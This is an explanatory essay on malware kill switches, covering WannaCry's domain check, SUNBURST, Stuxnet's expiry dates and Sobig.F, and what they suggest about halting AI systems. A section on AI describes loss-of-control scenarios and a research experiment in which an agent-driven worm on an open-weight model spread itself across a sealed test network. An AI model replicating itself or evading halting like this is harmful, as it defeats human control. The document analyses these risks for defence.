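# Malware kill switches and what they suggest for shutting down AI systems

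## Self-spreading software and what an off-switch has to do

Malware is software put on a computer to damage it, steal from it or use it without the owner's consent. Some malware spreads by itself, and some of that has had a kill switch, a built-in condition or command that makes the running software stop, whether or not its author intended it for that purpose. WannaCry stopped spreading after a researcher registered a web domain, Stuxnet carried expiry dates, and police removed Emotet with a command sent through its own control servers, but nobody could recall NotPetya once it was released. AI developers and governments now face the similar problem of how to halt a running AI system, including any copies that have left the developer's control.

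### How a worm spreads

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without a person's help. A virus attaches itself to files and usually needs somebody to open them. Weaver, Paxson and colleagues (2003) acknowledge in *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* that the distinction is not sharp, and they count as worms some email programs that need the recipient to click. Their taxonomy divides a worm's operation into a series of steps, and defenders can interrupt it at any of them.

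The program has to find a machine first. Many worms scan, trying network addresses in sequence or at random until something answers. Others read the lists of addresses that an infected computer already holds. The Morris worm did this in 1988, when the internet was so sparse that random tries would mostly have hit nothing. A few wait until another machine contacts the infected one. Scanning is conspicuous enough for network equipment to detect, but it can still be quick. Code Red, a 2001 worm that attacked Microsoft's web server software, infected about 360,000 machines in roughly twelve hours. About ten million machines ran that software, but the 360,000 may have been nearly all of those that were both vulnerable and open to the internet.

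A worm needs a weakness to get into a machine. The fastest worms use a flaw in an always-on service, such as a web server, and start running as soon as they arrive. Slower ones land on the disk but don't run until someone logs in or restarts the machine. The slowest depend on persuading someone to open an attachment.

The worm then copies itself to the new computer. The copy may come from the machine that broke in, or the new computer may fetch parts of it from one central site. If defenders take that site offline, new victims have nowhere to fetch from. But Weaver and colleagues point out that there is no single source to remove when every infected machine hands out copies.

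The last part of malware is the payload, which does the damage rather than the spreading. A payload might erase files, encrypt them for ransom or send junk mail. In 2003 it was by far most common for a worm to have no payload, or one that did not work. Weaver and colleagues explain that a bug in the spreading code usually keeps a worm from spreading, while a broken payload doesn't slow it down. A worm without a payload can still do harm. The Morris worm and Slammer, a worm from 2003, both overloaded machines and networks just by copying themselves. The spreading code and the payload are independent of each other, so a switch that halts one may leave the other running.

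### Botnets, control servers and sinkholes

The simplest kind of worm receives no commands after its release and runs only the instructions its author built into it. A botnet is a set of infected machines controlled by the same operator. Each machine runs a small program that lets someone elsewhere issue commands to it. *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2013), a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, classes this program as a backdoor for that reason. The program typically fetches its commands from a command-and-control server, which can also supply updates. The two categories overlap because a worm can add machines to a botnet.

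Defenders can exploit this dependence on a server. Infected machines often find the server by its domain name, which the internet's directory, the DNS, translates into a numerical address. A sinkhole is a server that defenders run to receive the traffic malware sends to a domain or address. In *SinkMiner*, Rahbarinia, Perdisci and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to change the control domain's DNS entry so that infected machines contact the sinkhole's operator, such as a police force, instead of the criminals.

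Sometimes nobody owns the domain that the malware contacts, so a researcher can register it. Grooten (2017), in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*, calls this common practice. It shows researchers how many machines are infected and where they are, but only occasionally lets them control what the malware does.

A sinkhole can cut the operator off from infected machines without removing the malware from them. In 2016, authorities disrupted Avalanche, a criminal service that provided control servers for twenty strains of malware. Machines infected with Avalanche malware were still connecting to sinkholes about six years later, according to *Sinkhole Events & Sinkhole HTTP Reports* (2022), training slides from Shadowserver, an organisation that collects sinkhole data and warns network owners about infections.

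### Three jobs that people call "stopping"

An off-switch might prevent new infections, stop the copies already running, or undo the damage. Souppaya and Scarfone divide the response to an outbreak in much the same way, into containment, eradication and recovery, though their containment also includes limiting further harm on already infected machines. They warn that success at one job does not ensure success at the next. Malware that has stopped spreading may still send out private data or replace system files on the machines it has infected.

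Few switches do more than one of these jobs. A vaccine is a change to a computer that stops a given piece of malware from running there, and it protects only that computer. A kill date is a date in the malware's own code after which it stops spreading or running. If it only stops spreading, it keeps running on computers already infected. An uninstall command makes malware remove itself from the infected machine, which is about the most a switch can do, but it still leaves much to be done.

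Switching malware off doesn't repair the damage it has done. Repair is separate work, and it mostly depends on someone having kept good backups. Files that the payload has encrypted stay encrypted, and once an outsider has had full control of a machine, its owner can't easily tell what else happened there. Souppaya and Scarfone therefore recommend rebuilding such machines from clean copies instead of just removing the malware. They also describe how infections can return when someone restores a backup that contains the malware or plugs in a removable drive that has been unused for years.

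### Four questions about any off-switch

How useful an off-switch is depends on what signal stops the software, who can send it, how many copies receive it, and what happens when no signal arrives.

Besides a message, the signal can be a date on the computer's clock, a file in a particular folder, or the existence of some domain. The condition works as a kill switch even if the author added it for a different purpose.

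Two old worms show the extremes of who can send a stop command. Code Red II opened a backdoor that anyone with a web browser could use. Weaver and colleagues mention websites that used it to send infected machines the commands to disable the web server software and restart. The backdoor helped defenders, but it gave other criminals the same access. Hybris, a worm that collected new code from internet newsgroups, ran a new module only if it passed a cryptographic check, so an outsider could not easily have sent it a stop command.

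Someone who is able to send a signal may not have the authority to send it. Souppaya and Scarfone advise organisations to write down in advance who may order drastic measures, such as cutting part of a network off from the internet, and under what circumstances. An organisation might decide to leave an infected machine connected because losing what it does would do more harm.

Reach is the share of running copies that receive a stop signal and obey it. It is zero unless there is a recall path, a channel through which someone can stop copies that have already been released. Even with a recall path, some copies will probably miss the signal, because a machine that is switched off or disconnected can't receive it. Defenders who scan a network for infections miss machines for the same reason, so Souppaya and Scarfone tell them to repeat the scan. Reach is lower when the signal has to go through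 people. If the stop signal is an email asking staff to disconnect their computers, some won't read it, and some who do will make mistakes in following it.

When a stop signal misses some infected machines, the harm depends on whether the machines it reached are still vulnerable. Suppose the signal clears a worm from 95 of every 100 infected computers. If those 95 still have the flaw that let the worm in, the other five can reinfect them. If someone has fixed the flaw, the other five are only a minor problem. This is roughly the reasoning behind the advice in Souppaya and Scarfone to keep emergency restrictions in place until few infected and few vulnerable machines remain.

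### Running by default and stopping by default

A modern walk-behind lawnmower stops by default, meaning that it halts when no signal arrives. The blade turns only while the operator holds a bar on the handle, so somebody who trips or faints doesn't need to find a switch. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Requirements for Walk-Behind Power Lawn Mowers, 16 C.F.R. Part 1205* requires the blade to stop within three seconds after the operator lets go. A ceiling fan, by contrast, runs by default. It keeps turning until someone switches it off, and if the switch breaks in the "on" position, it continues to turn.

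A machine that stops by default will sometimes stop unnecessarily, as when the mower cuts out because the operator wanted to move a branch. This is acceptable for a mower, but it would be a bigger problem for a machine that people depend on from minute to minute.

Worms mostly run by default, which suits an attacker because a worm that needed a constant go-ahead from its operator would halt as soon as defenders blocked the channel. Software with a kill date is a mixed case because it runs by default until the date and stops by default after it. No one has to send a signal, but the computer's clock must be roughly right.

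Unlike the mower, some malware does damage when it loses a signal. Souppaya and Scarfone describe malware that contacts another machine at intervals and overwrites the whole hard drive if the connection fails, so a defender who unplugs the network cable makes things worse. They suggest that responders should not assume a disconnected machine is safe, and should often start removing the malware as soon as they can.

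### Why compare malware with AI

The AI models behind today's chatbots consist largely of model weights, which are numbers stored in a file. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough hardware can run the model. Running a trained model to get outputs is called inference. Between runs, the weights do nothing, like any other file on a disk. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools so that it can take a series of actions by itself, such as creating files or doing things on the web. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also defines an agent as pursuing goals with little or no human oversight.

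Ending inference on one computer is normally no harder than closing any other program, but stopping every copy of a model can be harder. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that those who do can use and modify the model without restriction. Its developer is then in something like the position of a worm's author, with copies running on other people's machines. This is the main reason people compare AI systems with worms. The comparison also bears on what Bengio and colleagues call a loss of control scenario, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Their definition of control explicitly includes the ability to halt a system that acts in unwanted ways.

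*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental worm that ran on an open-weight model. The researchers released it inside a sealed virtual network of 33 machines. Infected machines with a suitable graphics chip ran copies of the model, which also did the reasoning for infected machines without one. Over fifteen seven-day runs, the worm copied itself to an average of about 20 machines. The researchers had planted at least one weakness in every machine and installed no active defences, so the worm would presumably have spread less easily in a real network. But it needed no AI company's service, so no company could have cut it off. The technology press has since covered the idea. In October, *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026) introduced general readers to "AI worms" as a threat that the AI company Anthropic had identified in a new report.

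The most obvious difference is that ordinary malware follows fixed instructions. A conventional worm tries only the break-in methods its author gave it. If it has a kill switch, an analyst can find it in the code, and every copy of that version contains the same one. The worm that Guan and colleagues built worked out its methods as it ran, and it exploited three flaws that became public only after its model's training data ended. A model's weights contain no comparable line of code that an analyst could read to learn what will make the system stop. Bengio and colleagues observe that even developers often struggle to predict how their models will behave.

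## WannaCry: a halt triggered by registering a domain

WannaCry was a worm that carried ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands money to unlock them. It began spreading on Friday 12 May 2017 and affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report on the attack's effect on the National Health Service (NHS) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. The worm exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, but many owners had not installed the fix. NotPetya exploited the same flaw that June. The US government later blamed North Korea for WannaCry. The outbreak largely subsided within hours because a researcher registered a web domain.

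### How the check worked

When WannaCry broke into a computer, it first tried to open a web page at an address about forty characters long. Nobody had registered the domain, so on an ordinary computer the attempt failed. Lee, Mercer and colleagues at Talos, Cisco's security research group, noticed that most of the characters came from the top two letter rows of a keyboard, as if someone had typed them at random.

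After a failed attempt, the program installed itself as a Windows service, a background program that starts whenever the computer does. It then searched the local network and the internet for more machines to infect, while a separate component encrypted files on the infected computer. If the attempt succeeded, the program exited without installing the service, encrypting any files or attacking other machines.

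The worm accepted any reply without checking for a password or a signed command, so anyone who put a web server at that address could stop it.

The check ran only when the program started. *WannaCry* (2017), a report published two weeks after the outbreak by Kryptos Logic, the security company behind the halt, explains that the service repeated the check each time Windows restarted. The service also stopped scanning for new victims after 24 hours, until the next restart. A copy already running when the domain came online would therefore not have detected the change. It could have kept attacking other machines for up to a day, but the new copy on each machine it broke into would have run the check and exited.

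### 12 May 2017, hour by hour

Lee and colleagues report requests for the domain starting at 8:24 a.m. British time. Shortly before 10, Talos's decoy machines recorded a rise in scanning. The worm infected 7,000 computers in its first hour, according to a summary of later congressional testimony by the legal news site JD Supra.

Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher at Kryptos Logic who wrote online as MalwareTech, was supposed to be on holiday that week. According to his account, *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017), he checked a British platform for sharing news of threats at around 10 and saw nothing significant. When he came home from lunch at about 2:30, the platform was full of posts about NHS systems going down across the country. He got a copy of the malware from another researcher and ran it in a test environment, where it looked up an unregistered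 domain. He registered the domain, which cost $10.69, according to PC Gamer's *WannaCry ransomware could still wreak havoc if there’s an internet outage*.

Hutchins registered the domain as a matter of routine. His job was to track botnets and look for ways to stop them, and he had registered several thousand such domains in the previous year. He would normally sinkhole a domain first and later study the code for a way to take control of the malware. He did not know at the time that sinkholing the WannaCry domain had already stopped the worm.

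The first sign of the halt came seconds after the domain went live, when an analyst at Talos asked for Hutchins's sample and could not get it to do anything. Hutchins had no time to find out why, because his sinkhole servers were close to their limit. A large botnet his team had sinkholed the week before was using up the bandwidth.

NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, declared a major incident at 4 pm. At about 6:23 pm Hutchins asked an employee to check whether the worm would move on to other domains, as some malware does. About five minutes later the employee wrongly reported that registering the domain had set off the encryption, which caused a fair amount of panic. Another researcher then showed Hutchins a tweet in which Darien Huss, of the security company Proofpoint, stated the opposite.

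To settle the matter, Hutchins ran the worm again, and nothing happened. He then changed a setting on his test machine so it could not reach the domain, and this time the worm encrypted the files.

NHS England began coordinating the health service's response under its emergency plans at 6:45 pm. By then, the worm had probably been shutting itself down on newly infected machines for about three hours. The National Audit Office dates the kill switch's activation to the evening, but that is when people learned of it. Salim Neino, Kryptos Logic's chief executive, told Congress in *Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino* (2017) that his team found the domain check at about 3 pm British time and then registered the domain. This fits the order of events in Hutchins's account, though neither man gives the minute the domain came online.

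### Why the check was there

Only WannaCry's creators know why they included the check. They may have wanted a way to stop the worm if it spread too far, and they could have done so at any time by registering the domain. But anybody else could register it too, and a researcher was almost certain to do so first. Better designs were available, such as the cryptographic check that kept outsiders from sending code to the Hybris worm.

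Hutchins came to believe that the check was a badly designed test for a sandbox, an isolated environment in which analysts run suspicious programs. Some sandboxes answer every web request themselves, even if the domain does not exist. Malware can exploit this by contacting a domain that should not exist. If it gets a reply, it is probably in a sandbox, and it exits before an analyst can learn much. The MalwareTech post mentions earlier malware, Necurs, which looks up five random domains and exits if they all return the same address. WannaCry used a single fixed domain, so once Hutchins had registered it, every infected computer that could reach it looked like a sandbox.

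Neino also described the check as something that looked like an "anti-detection mechanism", but he and Hutchins worked for the same company, so their agreement is not independent. Peter Mackenzie, of the security company Sophos, also considered the sandbox test the more likely explanation. *WannaCry Aftershock*, his 2019 study of the worm's later history, gives the same reasoning as Hutchins and adds no new evidence about the worm's authors.

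Grooten finds neither explanation satisfactory, because malware authors know that researchers quickly register such domains, and there are much better ways both to build a kill switch and to detect a sandbox. This objection seems to weigh more heavily against the deliberate switch. A sandbox test works until someone registers the domain, so its author only had to overlook what would happen after that. Someone building a deliberate switch would have had to overlook who could use it, which is the main thing to get right. The evidence is still circumstantial, because an unregistered, random-looking domain would serve either purpose.

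### Machines the halt came too late for

The domain did nothing for files that the worm had already encrypted, and Mackenzie warned victims that paying the ransom would not recover them.

In England, the worm infected 34 of the 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and similar services, and locked them out of devices. It also infected 603 other NHS organisations, nearly all family doctors' practices. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that the true total was above 19,000. Five hospitals had to divert emergency patients. Of the 34 trusts, 29 were in two NHS regions (the North, and the Midlands and East). NHS England believes this is because the worm hit those regions early in the day, before the halt.

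A further 46 trusts reported disruption but no infection. Some had shut down email and other systems because advice from national bodies had not reached them in time. The shutdowns and infections made it hard for those bodies to contact trusts by email, so staff used telephones and WhatsApp instead. The domain stopped the worm without anyone at a hospital having to read a message. The National Audit Office lists another 21 trusts whose systems contacted the domain without locking anyone out. Some had probably been infected after the halt, while others may have contacted the domain during their own security work.

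Nobody knows how many machines WannaCry reached before Hutchins registered the domain. Two weeks after the outbreak, Kryptos Logic estimated that the payload had disrupted a few hundred thousand machines. In June, Neino told Congress that the worm may have affected one to two million systems before the registration. The figures may differ partly because they count different things, since a machine can be infected without its files being encrypted. But both are extrapolated from sinkhole traffic, which began only when Hutchins registered the domain.

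### Machines that could not reach the domain

The halt worked only on computers that could connect to the new website, and some could not. Many organisations make their computers use a proxy, a server that relays and filters web traffic. WannaCry's check ignored proxy settings and tried to connect directly. On such a network the check could fail and the worm would encrypt the files, even though a browser on the same computer could open the page.

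Other machines lost the protection because someone had blocked the domain. Blocking domains that malware contacts is normally good practice, but here it had the same effect as leaving the domain unregistered. Kryptos Logic suspected that some internet providers and firewall operators had blocked it for a time, unknowingly putting their users at greater risk.

On 15 May, Ullrich (2017), in *WannaCry/WannaCrypt Ransomware Summary*, advised network managers to make sure their machines could reach the kill switch website without a proxy, and never to block it. If direct access was impossible, they could set up a web server on their own network and send requests for the domain there. A reader commented that this server had to reply, because the kill switch would not work if the domain were redirected to an address where no web server answered. The reader's internet provider had cut off his connection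 that weekend because his browser had looked up the domain. Any customer with a real infection would presumably have lost access to the kill switch in the same way.

Ullrich also recommended a vaccine. The worm would not run on a machine that had a particular entry in the Windows registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. A security company had released a tool that added the entry. Unlike the domain, the vaccine worked without a network connection.

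There is no count of the machines the domain failed to protect, because a machine that cannot reach the sinkhole leaves no trace there. Kryptos Logic's end-of-year review, *WannaCry* (2017), assumes that proxies, filters and antivirus software hid a substantial number of infection attempts.

### Keeping the sinkhole online

WannaCry ran by default, so the halt lasted only while the website stayed up. If the site had gone down, machines carrying the worm would have started spreading it again at their next restart, and newly infected machines would have lost their files.

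Attackers tried to bring this about almost as soon as news of the halt was public. They flooded the sinkhole with traffic from botnets built with Mirai, malware that had helped knock major websites offline the year before. The floods peaked at 20 gigabits per second, according to HackRead's *Hackers trying to bring back WannaCry attacks by DDoSing its KillSwitch*. Hutchins did not think WannaCry's creators were responsible. IBTimes India reports his view that other hackers were trying to restart the outbreak for fun, since they stood to make no money from it. He also said that someone in China seemed to have tried to steal the domain, according to IBTimes UK's *Chinese hackers try to take control of WannaCry ransomware kill switch*. A thief who got the domain could have taken the website down without a botnet.

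Someone on the defenders' side could have caused the same result by mistake. A server that receives traffic from thousands of infected machines can look to an outsider like a criminal's control server, and Hutchins thanked Britain's National Cyber Security Centre for helping to ensure that nobody mistook the sinkholes for one.

The sinkhole stayed online through all this. Kryptos Logic had expanded its servers beforehand, and the hosting company OVH handled the floods of traffic. Amazon and Cloudflare offered free help later in the week. Kryptos Logic thought that an outage in the first 48 hours could plausibly have let the worm start spreading again.

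The work of keeping the domain online then went on for years. By December 2017, Kryptos Logic had counted about 900 million prevented attacks. This figure measures connections to the domain, and one machine can make many of them through restarts and repeated infections. Cloudflare was hosting the domain by the time of a later end-of-year count, reported by PC Gamer, which found about 2.7 million connections in 24 hours from some 220,000 internet addresses.

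The halt may have slowed the clean-up. When the worm exits, the computer shows no ransom note, so its owner has no obvious reason to look for a problem. But the worm has still broken in, and the flaw it used remains open to other attackers. In one organisation, Kryptos Logic saw a single infection on 18 May grow to nearly 150,000 connections by 25 May, from which it inferred at least 15,000 machines. In June it recorded about 275,000 attempts in two days at a hospital on the US east coast. Neino thought it very likely that the hospital's managers were still unaware of the problem.

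The worm kept infecting new computers because of old software. Companies often set up computers from a stored copy of Windows, and if that copy predated Microsoft's fix, a new computer could be infected before it downloaded updates. Changes to networks and firewalls exposed other computers. In July 2017, six million connections to the domain came from a US cloud provider's network in two days.

### Altered versions

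Registering the domain stopped only those copies of WannaCry that checked it and were programmed to exit if it responded. The day after the outbreak, Hutchins warned that the attackers could remove the check and try again.

New versions appeared that weekend. On Sunday 14 May a colleague sent one to Matthieu Suiche, a security researcher who publishes as msuiche. msuiche's *WannaCry* (2017) reports that this version's domain differed from the original by two letters. Suiche found the new domain in the code in less than a minute and registered it immediately. He directed it to the sinkhole that Hutchins's team was running, and about 10,000 machines in 76 countries soon contacted it. The security company Check Point registered a third domain on 15 May. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reports that this domain received about one connection a second.

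Oddly, these versions still had a check, though whoever altered the domain could have deleted it instead. Kryptos Logic concluded that someone with basic skills had edited the original file and must have meant researchers to find the new domains. These versions hardly spread in its data. They are therefore weak evidence of what WannaCry's creators intended.

Another file that surfaced on 14 May had no working check. Someone had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files, but researchers had not yet seen it on any victim's machine. Suiche found signs that its maker had edited the finished program without the source code. The file could spread but not encrypt anything, because the archive that held the ransomware was corrupt. Suiche expected the attackers to fix this soon.

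Apparently nobody did, and the faulty version came to dominate. Sophos's antivirus software blocked WannaCry 5.1 million times on customers' machines in the last three months of 2018. Mackenzie found 12,481 different files among these detections, and the original file accounted for just 40 detections. Sophos could obtain 2,725 of the files, which made up 97.8 per cent of the detections. All 2,725 bypassed the check and had a corrupt archive. The most common, with 29 per cent of detections, was the file that someone had uploaded to VirusTotal on 14 May 2017.

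Selection can explain this outcome. Copies that ignored the domain could spread where the original could not, and owners had no reason to remove copies that encrypted nothing. Mackenzie adds that WannaCry skips machines that already have it, so the harmless versions gave some protection against the dangerous one, though he warns against relying on this. Kryptos Logic instead concluded from the code that the worm attacks any vulnerable machine, including those already infected.

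The domain still seems to have been stopping the ransomware in 2019. Jamie Hankins, who ran the sinkhole with Hutchins, said that it had prevented about 60 million ransomware detonations that June alone. Mackenzie takes this figure as a sign that thousands of computers may still have carried the original worm. The figure may be too high. About half of the files that Sophos examined had lost the original address or contained a changed one, but many of the rest appear to have contacted the domain and ignored the result. Connections from those copies would look like prevented detonations at the sinkhole, although the domain had no effect on them.

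### SUNBURST: using a check on purpose

In December 2020, defenders used a similar network check to stop another piece of malware, this time knowing beforehand what triggering the check would do. The malware, SUNBURST, was a backdoor that intruders had hidden in updates to SolarWinds's network monitoring program, Orion. Nearly 18,000 customers may have received the updates, and many US federal agencies used Orion. SUNBURST did not spread by itself. It contacted a domain that the attackers controlled, which let them choose which victims to pursue.

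The security company FireEye found a condition in SUNBURST's code that made the malware shut down. Whenever SUNBURST looked up its control domain, it compared the IP address returned with a built-in list and terminated itself if the address was on it. The list covered the addresses that private networks use internally and four other blocks, one of which belonged to Microsoft, according to iTnews' *FireEye, GoDaddy and Microsoft flick SolarWinds SUNBURST 'killswitch'*. FireEye, Microsoft and the domain registrar GoDaddy therefore changed the domain's DNS entry to return an address from Microsoft's block.

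Computer Weekly suggests that the attackers probably put Microsoft's addresses on the list to help hide their activity. If so, SUNBURST provides a clear example of a check that was meant to avoid detection but that defenders could use as a kill switch, which makes the sandbox explanation of WannaCry's check a little more plausible.

Anyone could have stopped WannaCry by registering its unowned domain for about ten dollars, whereas the attackers already held SUNBURST's domain, so defenders needed the registrar's cooperation to take it over. SUNBURST's halt also appears to have been more durable. In a statement published by KrebsOnSecurity (2020), FireEye described the malware as terminating itself and preventing further execution, while WannaCry repeated its check at every restart.

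Blocking SUNBURST's domain interfered with the kill switch, as it had with WannaCry. Cisco's security products had been blocking the domain, which was sensible while the attackers controlled it. On 16 December, Talos unblocked it so that infected machines could receive the address that would shut the malware down.

The switch disabled any copy of SUNBURST, old or new, that was still contacting the domain, but it did not remove the intruders. FireEye had evidence that Orion had been compromised since March. In the intrusions it had investigated, the attackers had quickly set up other backdoors into the victim's network. These backdoors kept working after SUNBURST shut down, so each victim still had to search its own network for them.

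## Stuxnet: expiry dates and limits on spread

Stuxnet, a worm that became public in June 2010, had limits that worked without any connection, unlike WannaCry's kill switch, which depended on a website that infected machines could reach. Stuxnet spread among Windows computers in search of those that engineers use to program industrial controllers, and its payload sabotaged the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran. *Stuxnet Includes Expiration Date to Halt Spread of Malware* (Lemos, 2012) cites a book by the journalist David Sanger, whose White House sources confirmed that the United States and Israel had made Stuxnet.

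Stuxnet's target computers were probably not connected to the internet, so its developers could not rely on sending it commands. The security company Symantec explains in its *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) that the developers therefore built everything the sabotage needed into the program itself. Any limits on the worm's behavior had to be built in too. Stuxnet contacted two control servers when it could, and infected machines on the same local network passed newer versions to one another, but an isolated machine might never receive an update.

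### Limits on spread and on sabotage

USB sticks could carry the worm to computers that weren't connected to any network. Stuxnet deleted itself from a stick once the stick had infected three computers. An infected computer stopped copying the worm to new sticks 21 days after it was infected.

These limits applied to each stick and each computer, but nothing limited the total number of infections. During its three weeks, a computer could infect any number of sticks. Suppose the worm started on one computer, each infected computer passed it to one stick, and each stick infected three more computers. The number of new infections would triple every round, and the tenth round alone would add about 59,000 computers. Stuxnet also spread over local networks, where neither limit applied.

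The worm also exited if it found a particular value in the Windows registry. Symantec thought this was probably a "do not infect" marker. Setting that value on a machine would have protected it from infection, and the worm's developers may have done this on their own machines.

The strictest limit was on the payload. Before it changed anything, it checked that the controller was a certain Siemens model connected to at least 33 frequency converters, which set the speed of motors. The converters had to come from either of two manufacturers, one in Tehran and one in Finland. The payload then spent about 13 days confirming that the motors were running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz. After that, it pushed them to 1,410 hertz for a short time and, about 27 days later, slowed them almost to a standstill. On a computer without this equipment, Stuxnet could spread but had nothing to sabotage. This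 check probably prevented more harm than any of the dates did, although it did not stop any copy from running.

Part of Stuxnet's code, an unfinished attack on a second controller model, did not look for particular equipment. Symantec warned that this code could overwrite three values on an unrelated controller that had a data block with the same number, which might disrupt whatever that controller was running.

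While sabotaging its intended target, the payload also suspended the controller code that would normally respond to emergencies, so operators who noticed something wrong might not have been able to shut the plant down safely.

### The dates, version by version

Symantec researchers later found an older version of the worm. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, dates it to November 2007 or earlier. It spread only through infected project files for Step 7, the Siemens software that programs the controllers. The later 1.x versions, from June 2009, March 2010 and April 2010, had many more ways to spread.

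| Version | Date | What stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 January 2009 | Contact with control servers |
| 0.5 | 4 July 2009 | Infection of new computers |
| 1.x | 1 June 2011 | Spread through a flaw in Windows printing |
| 1.x | 24 June 2012 | Installation on new computers and copying to USB sticks |
| 1.x | 1 January 2030 | Spread through a flaw in Windows file sharing |

Version 0.5 stopped contacting its servers almost six months before it stopped spreading. Those servers could send it new code, so they were the developers' most direct way to recall it. During those months, the developers could no longer send an update over the internet. They could still have introduced one by hand, for example on a USB stick, and infected machines on the same network would have passed it on.

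Stuxnet's developers compiled the first 1.x version on 22 June 2009, twelve days before version 0.5 was due to stop infecting computers. This timing suggests that they used the cutoff date to retire the old version as its replacement came out.

Stuxnet's developers may also have extended the date after which it stopped spreading by USB stick. Symantec's dossier mentions that the April 2010 version had a later date than the March version, but it does not give either one. McDonald and colleagues list the same date, 24 June 2012, for all the 1.x versions. Any extension would have applied only to new copies and to old ones that received the update.

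### What stopped on 24 June 2012

Securelist's *The Day The Stuxnet Died*, a post by researchers at the security company Kaspersky, describes 24 June 2012 as the day the worm stopped infecting USB sticks. Symantec found the same date in the installer, which exited if the computer's clock showed a later date. The installer check matters more because it applied no matter how the worm arrived. An infected computer could in principle keep attacking other computers on its network through the file-sharing flaw until 2030, but a copy that reached a new computer after 24 June 2012 should have exited without installing itself.

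The date had much less effect on computers that were already infected. Neither Symantec nor Kaspersky describes a date check that removed an installed copy or stopped the payload. Stuxnet contained a routine that deleted its own files, but Symantec does not link that routine to any date. The industrial controllers work without a Windows computer attached, so a controller that Stuxnet had already reprogrammed would presumably have kept changing motor speeds after the date, until somebody reprogrammed it from a clean machine.

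It is uncertain why the authors chose that day. Roel Schouwenberg of Kaspersky told Lemos that it was "the end date of the mission". Securelist infers from the set of dates that the authors expected to have updated the worm well before June 2011 and to have retired or replaced it by June 2012. It also notes that Duqu, a related piece of spying malware, contains a number that can be read as 24 June 1982, exactly thirty years earlier. On that day a British Airways jumbo jet lost all four engines in a cloud of volcanic ash. The date may therefore have had some private meaning, though the authors could have picked it because the timing was convenient.

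### How far the worm had spread by then

VirusBlokAda, an antivirus company, reported Stuxnet on 17 June 2010, two years and a week before the stop date. By 29 September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 per cent of them in Iran. Symantec counted computers that contacted the worm's control servers, so it missed those with no internet connection, including the kind Stuxnet was built to find. It also recorded no new infections in Iran from 22 August, most likely because Iran had blocked connections to the servers.

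Symantec could partly reconstruct the worm's path because each copy kept a list of the computers it had passed through. From 3,280 samples, the company traced about 12,000 infections back to ten initial infections at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. Three of the ten came from the same USB stick on the same day. The 12,000 infections were spread over some 1,800 network domains, which Symantec took as a clear sign that the worm had escaped through the organisations' dealings with partners. In a note on the updated dossier, Symantec says the 12,000 were only a portion of all known infections, so the tracing does not show that every infection began at those five organisations.

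The limits on USB sticks may have slowed this down a little. In the reconstructed paths, an infected computer had usually passed the worm to only one other. Symantec thought the limits partly explained this, but that the small number of samples explained more of it, since further samples would probably have revealed more branches.

The stop date cannot have slowed Stuxnet's escape, which happened two years earlier. By June 2012, Microsoft had long since fixed the flaws that Stuxnet used to spread through USB sticks and printing, and antivirus programs had been detecting the worm since July 2010. Symantec had expected Stuxnet to keep infecting computers that nobody had updated, as worms of this kind usually do, and the stop date ended this remaining spread.

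### What a date can and cannot do

A kill date works without a message, a server or anyone's agreement, so it works on an isolated computer and even if the author has lost interest or is in prison. WannaCry's kill switch, by contrast, required Kryptos Logic to keep a website online for years, and a badly configured proxy could get in the way. A kill date can also work on machines that would miss a removal command like the one sent out in 2012 by the operators of Flame, another piece of state malware.

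But the author has to choose the date before release, when the right date is hardest to know. The worm may expire before it reaches its target if the date is too early, and if the date is too late, it keeps spreading long after it has completed its task or reached unintended systems.

After release, nobody can move the expiry date earlier without another way to reach the copies. When Stuxnet became public, its developers could perhaps have used their control servers to send out a version with an earlier date. That version would have reached only machines in contact with the servers, directly or through a neighbouring machine, and defenders later redirected the servers' domains. A developer could instead set a short expiry period and keep renewing it, as in proposals for AI chips whose permission to run expires, but renewal requires a channel to every machine that is supposed to keep running.

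An expiry date also depends on the computer's clock, and anyone who can edit the program can change the date. Two earlier outbreaks, Sobig.F and Code Red, show how much these weaknesses matter.

### Sobig.F: a date that ended the spread

Sobig.F was an email worm that appeared on 18 August 2003, the sixth in a series that had begun that January. According to *IT Braces for Next Worm* (Fisher, 2003), it produced more than a million copies of itself in its first day. At its peak, it was in one of every 17 emails that the filtering company MessageLabs inspected.

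The worm was programmed to stop spreading on 10 September. MessageLabs blocked as many as 600,000 copies a day until then, and fewer than 20,000 on the day itself. People cleaning their computers is unlikely to explain a fall of about thirtyfold on exactly that day.

Some copies of the worm kept arriving after its expiry date. Later that month, subscribers to Bugtraq, a mailing list about security flaws, wondered whether somebody had released a new version. Seltzer (2003), an editor at eWeek, asked whether it was the old worm with a new expiry date, but the researcher Peter Kruse had checked samples and found that they were all Sobig.F. Stewart (2003) suggested that they came from a computer whose date was set before the cutoff. Kletnieks (2003) described one such machine, which was still sending him 80 to 90 copies a day because its clock was at about 15 October 2002. It would have continued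 until August 2004 unless somebody corrected the clock or cleaned the machine. For an email worm this was mostly a nuisance, since a few machines with wrong clocks could not make the others start sending again.

The expiry date did not end the operator's control of infected computers. Symantec's *W32.Sobig.F@mm*, a statement issued during the outbreak, explains that the date stopped only the routines for sending email, spreading over networks and collecting addresses. After 10 September, an infected computer would still try to download updates from a list of servers during a set period of the day. The Register also reported that somebody still had to find and clean the infected machines.

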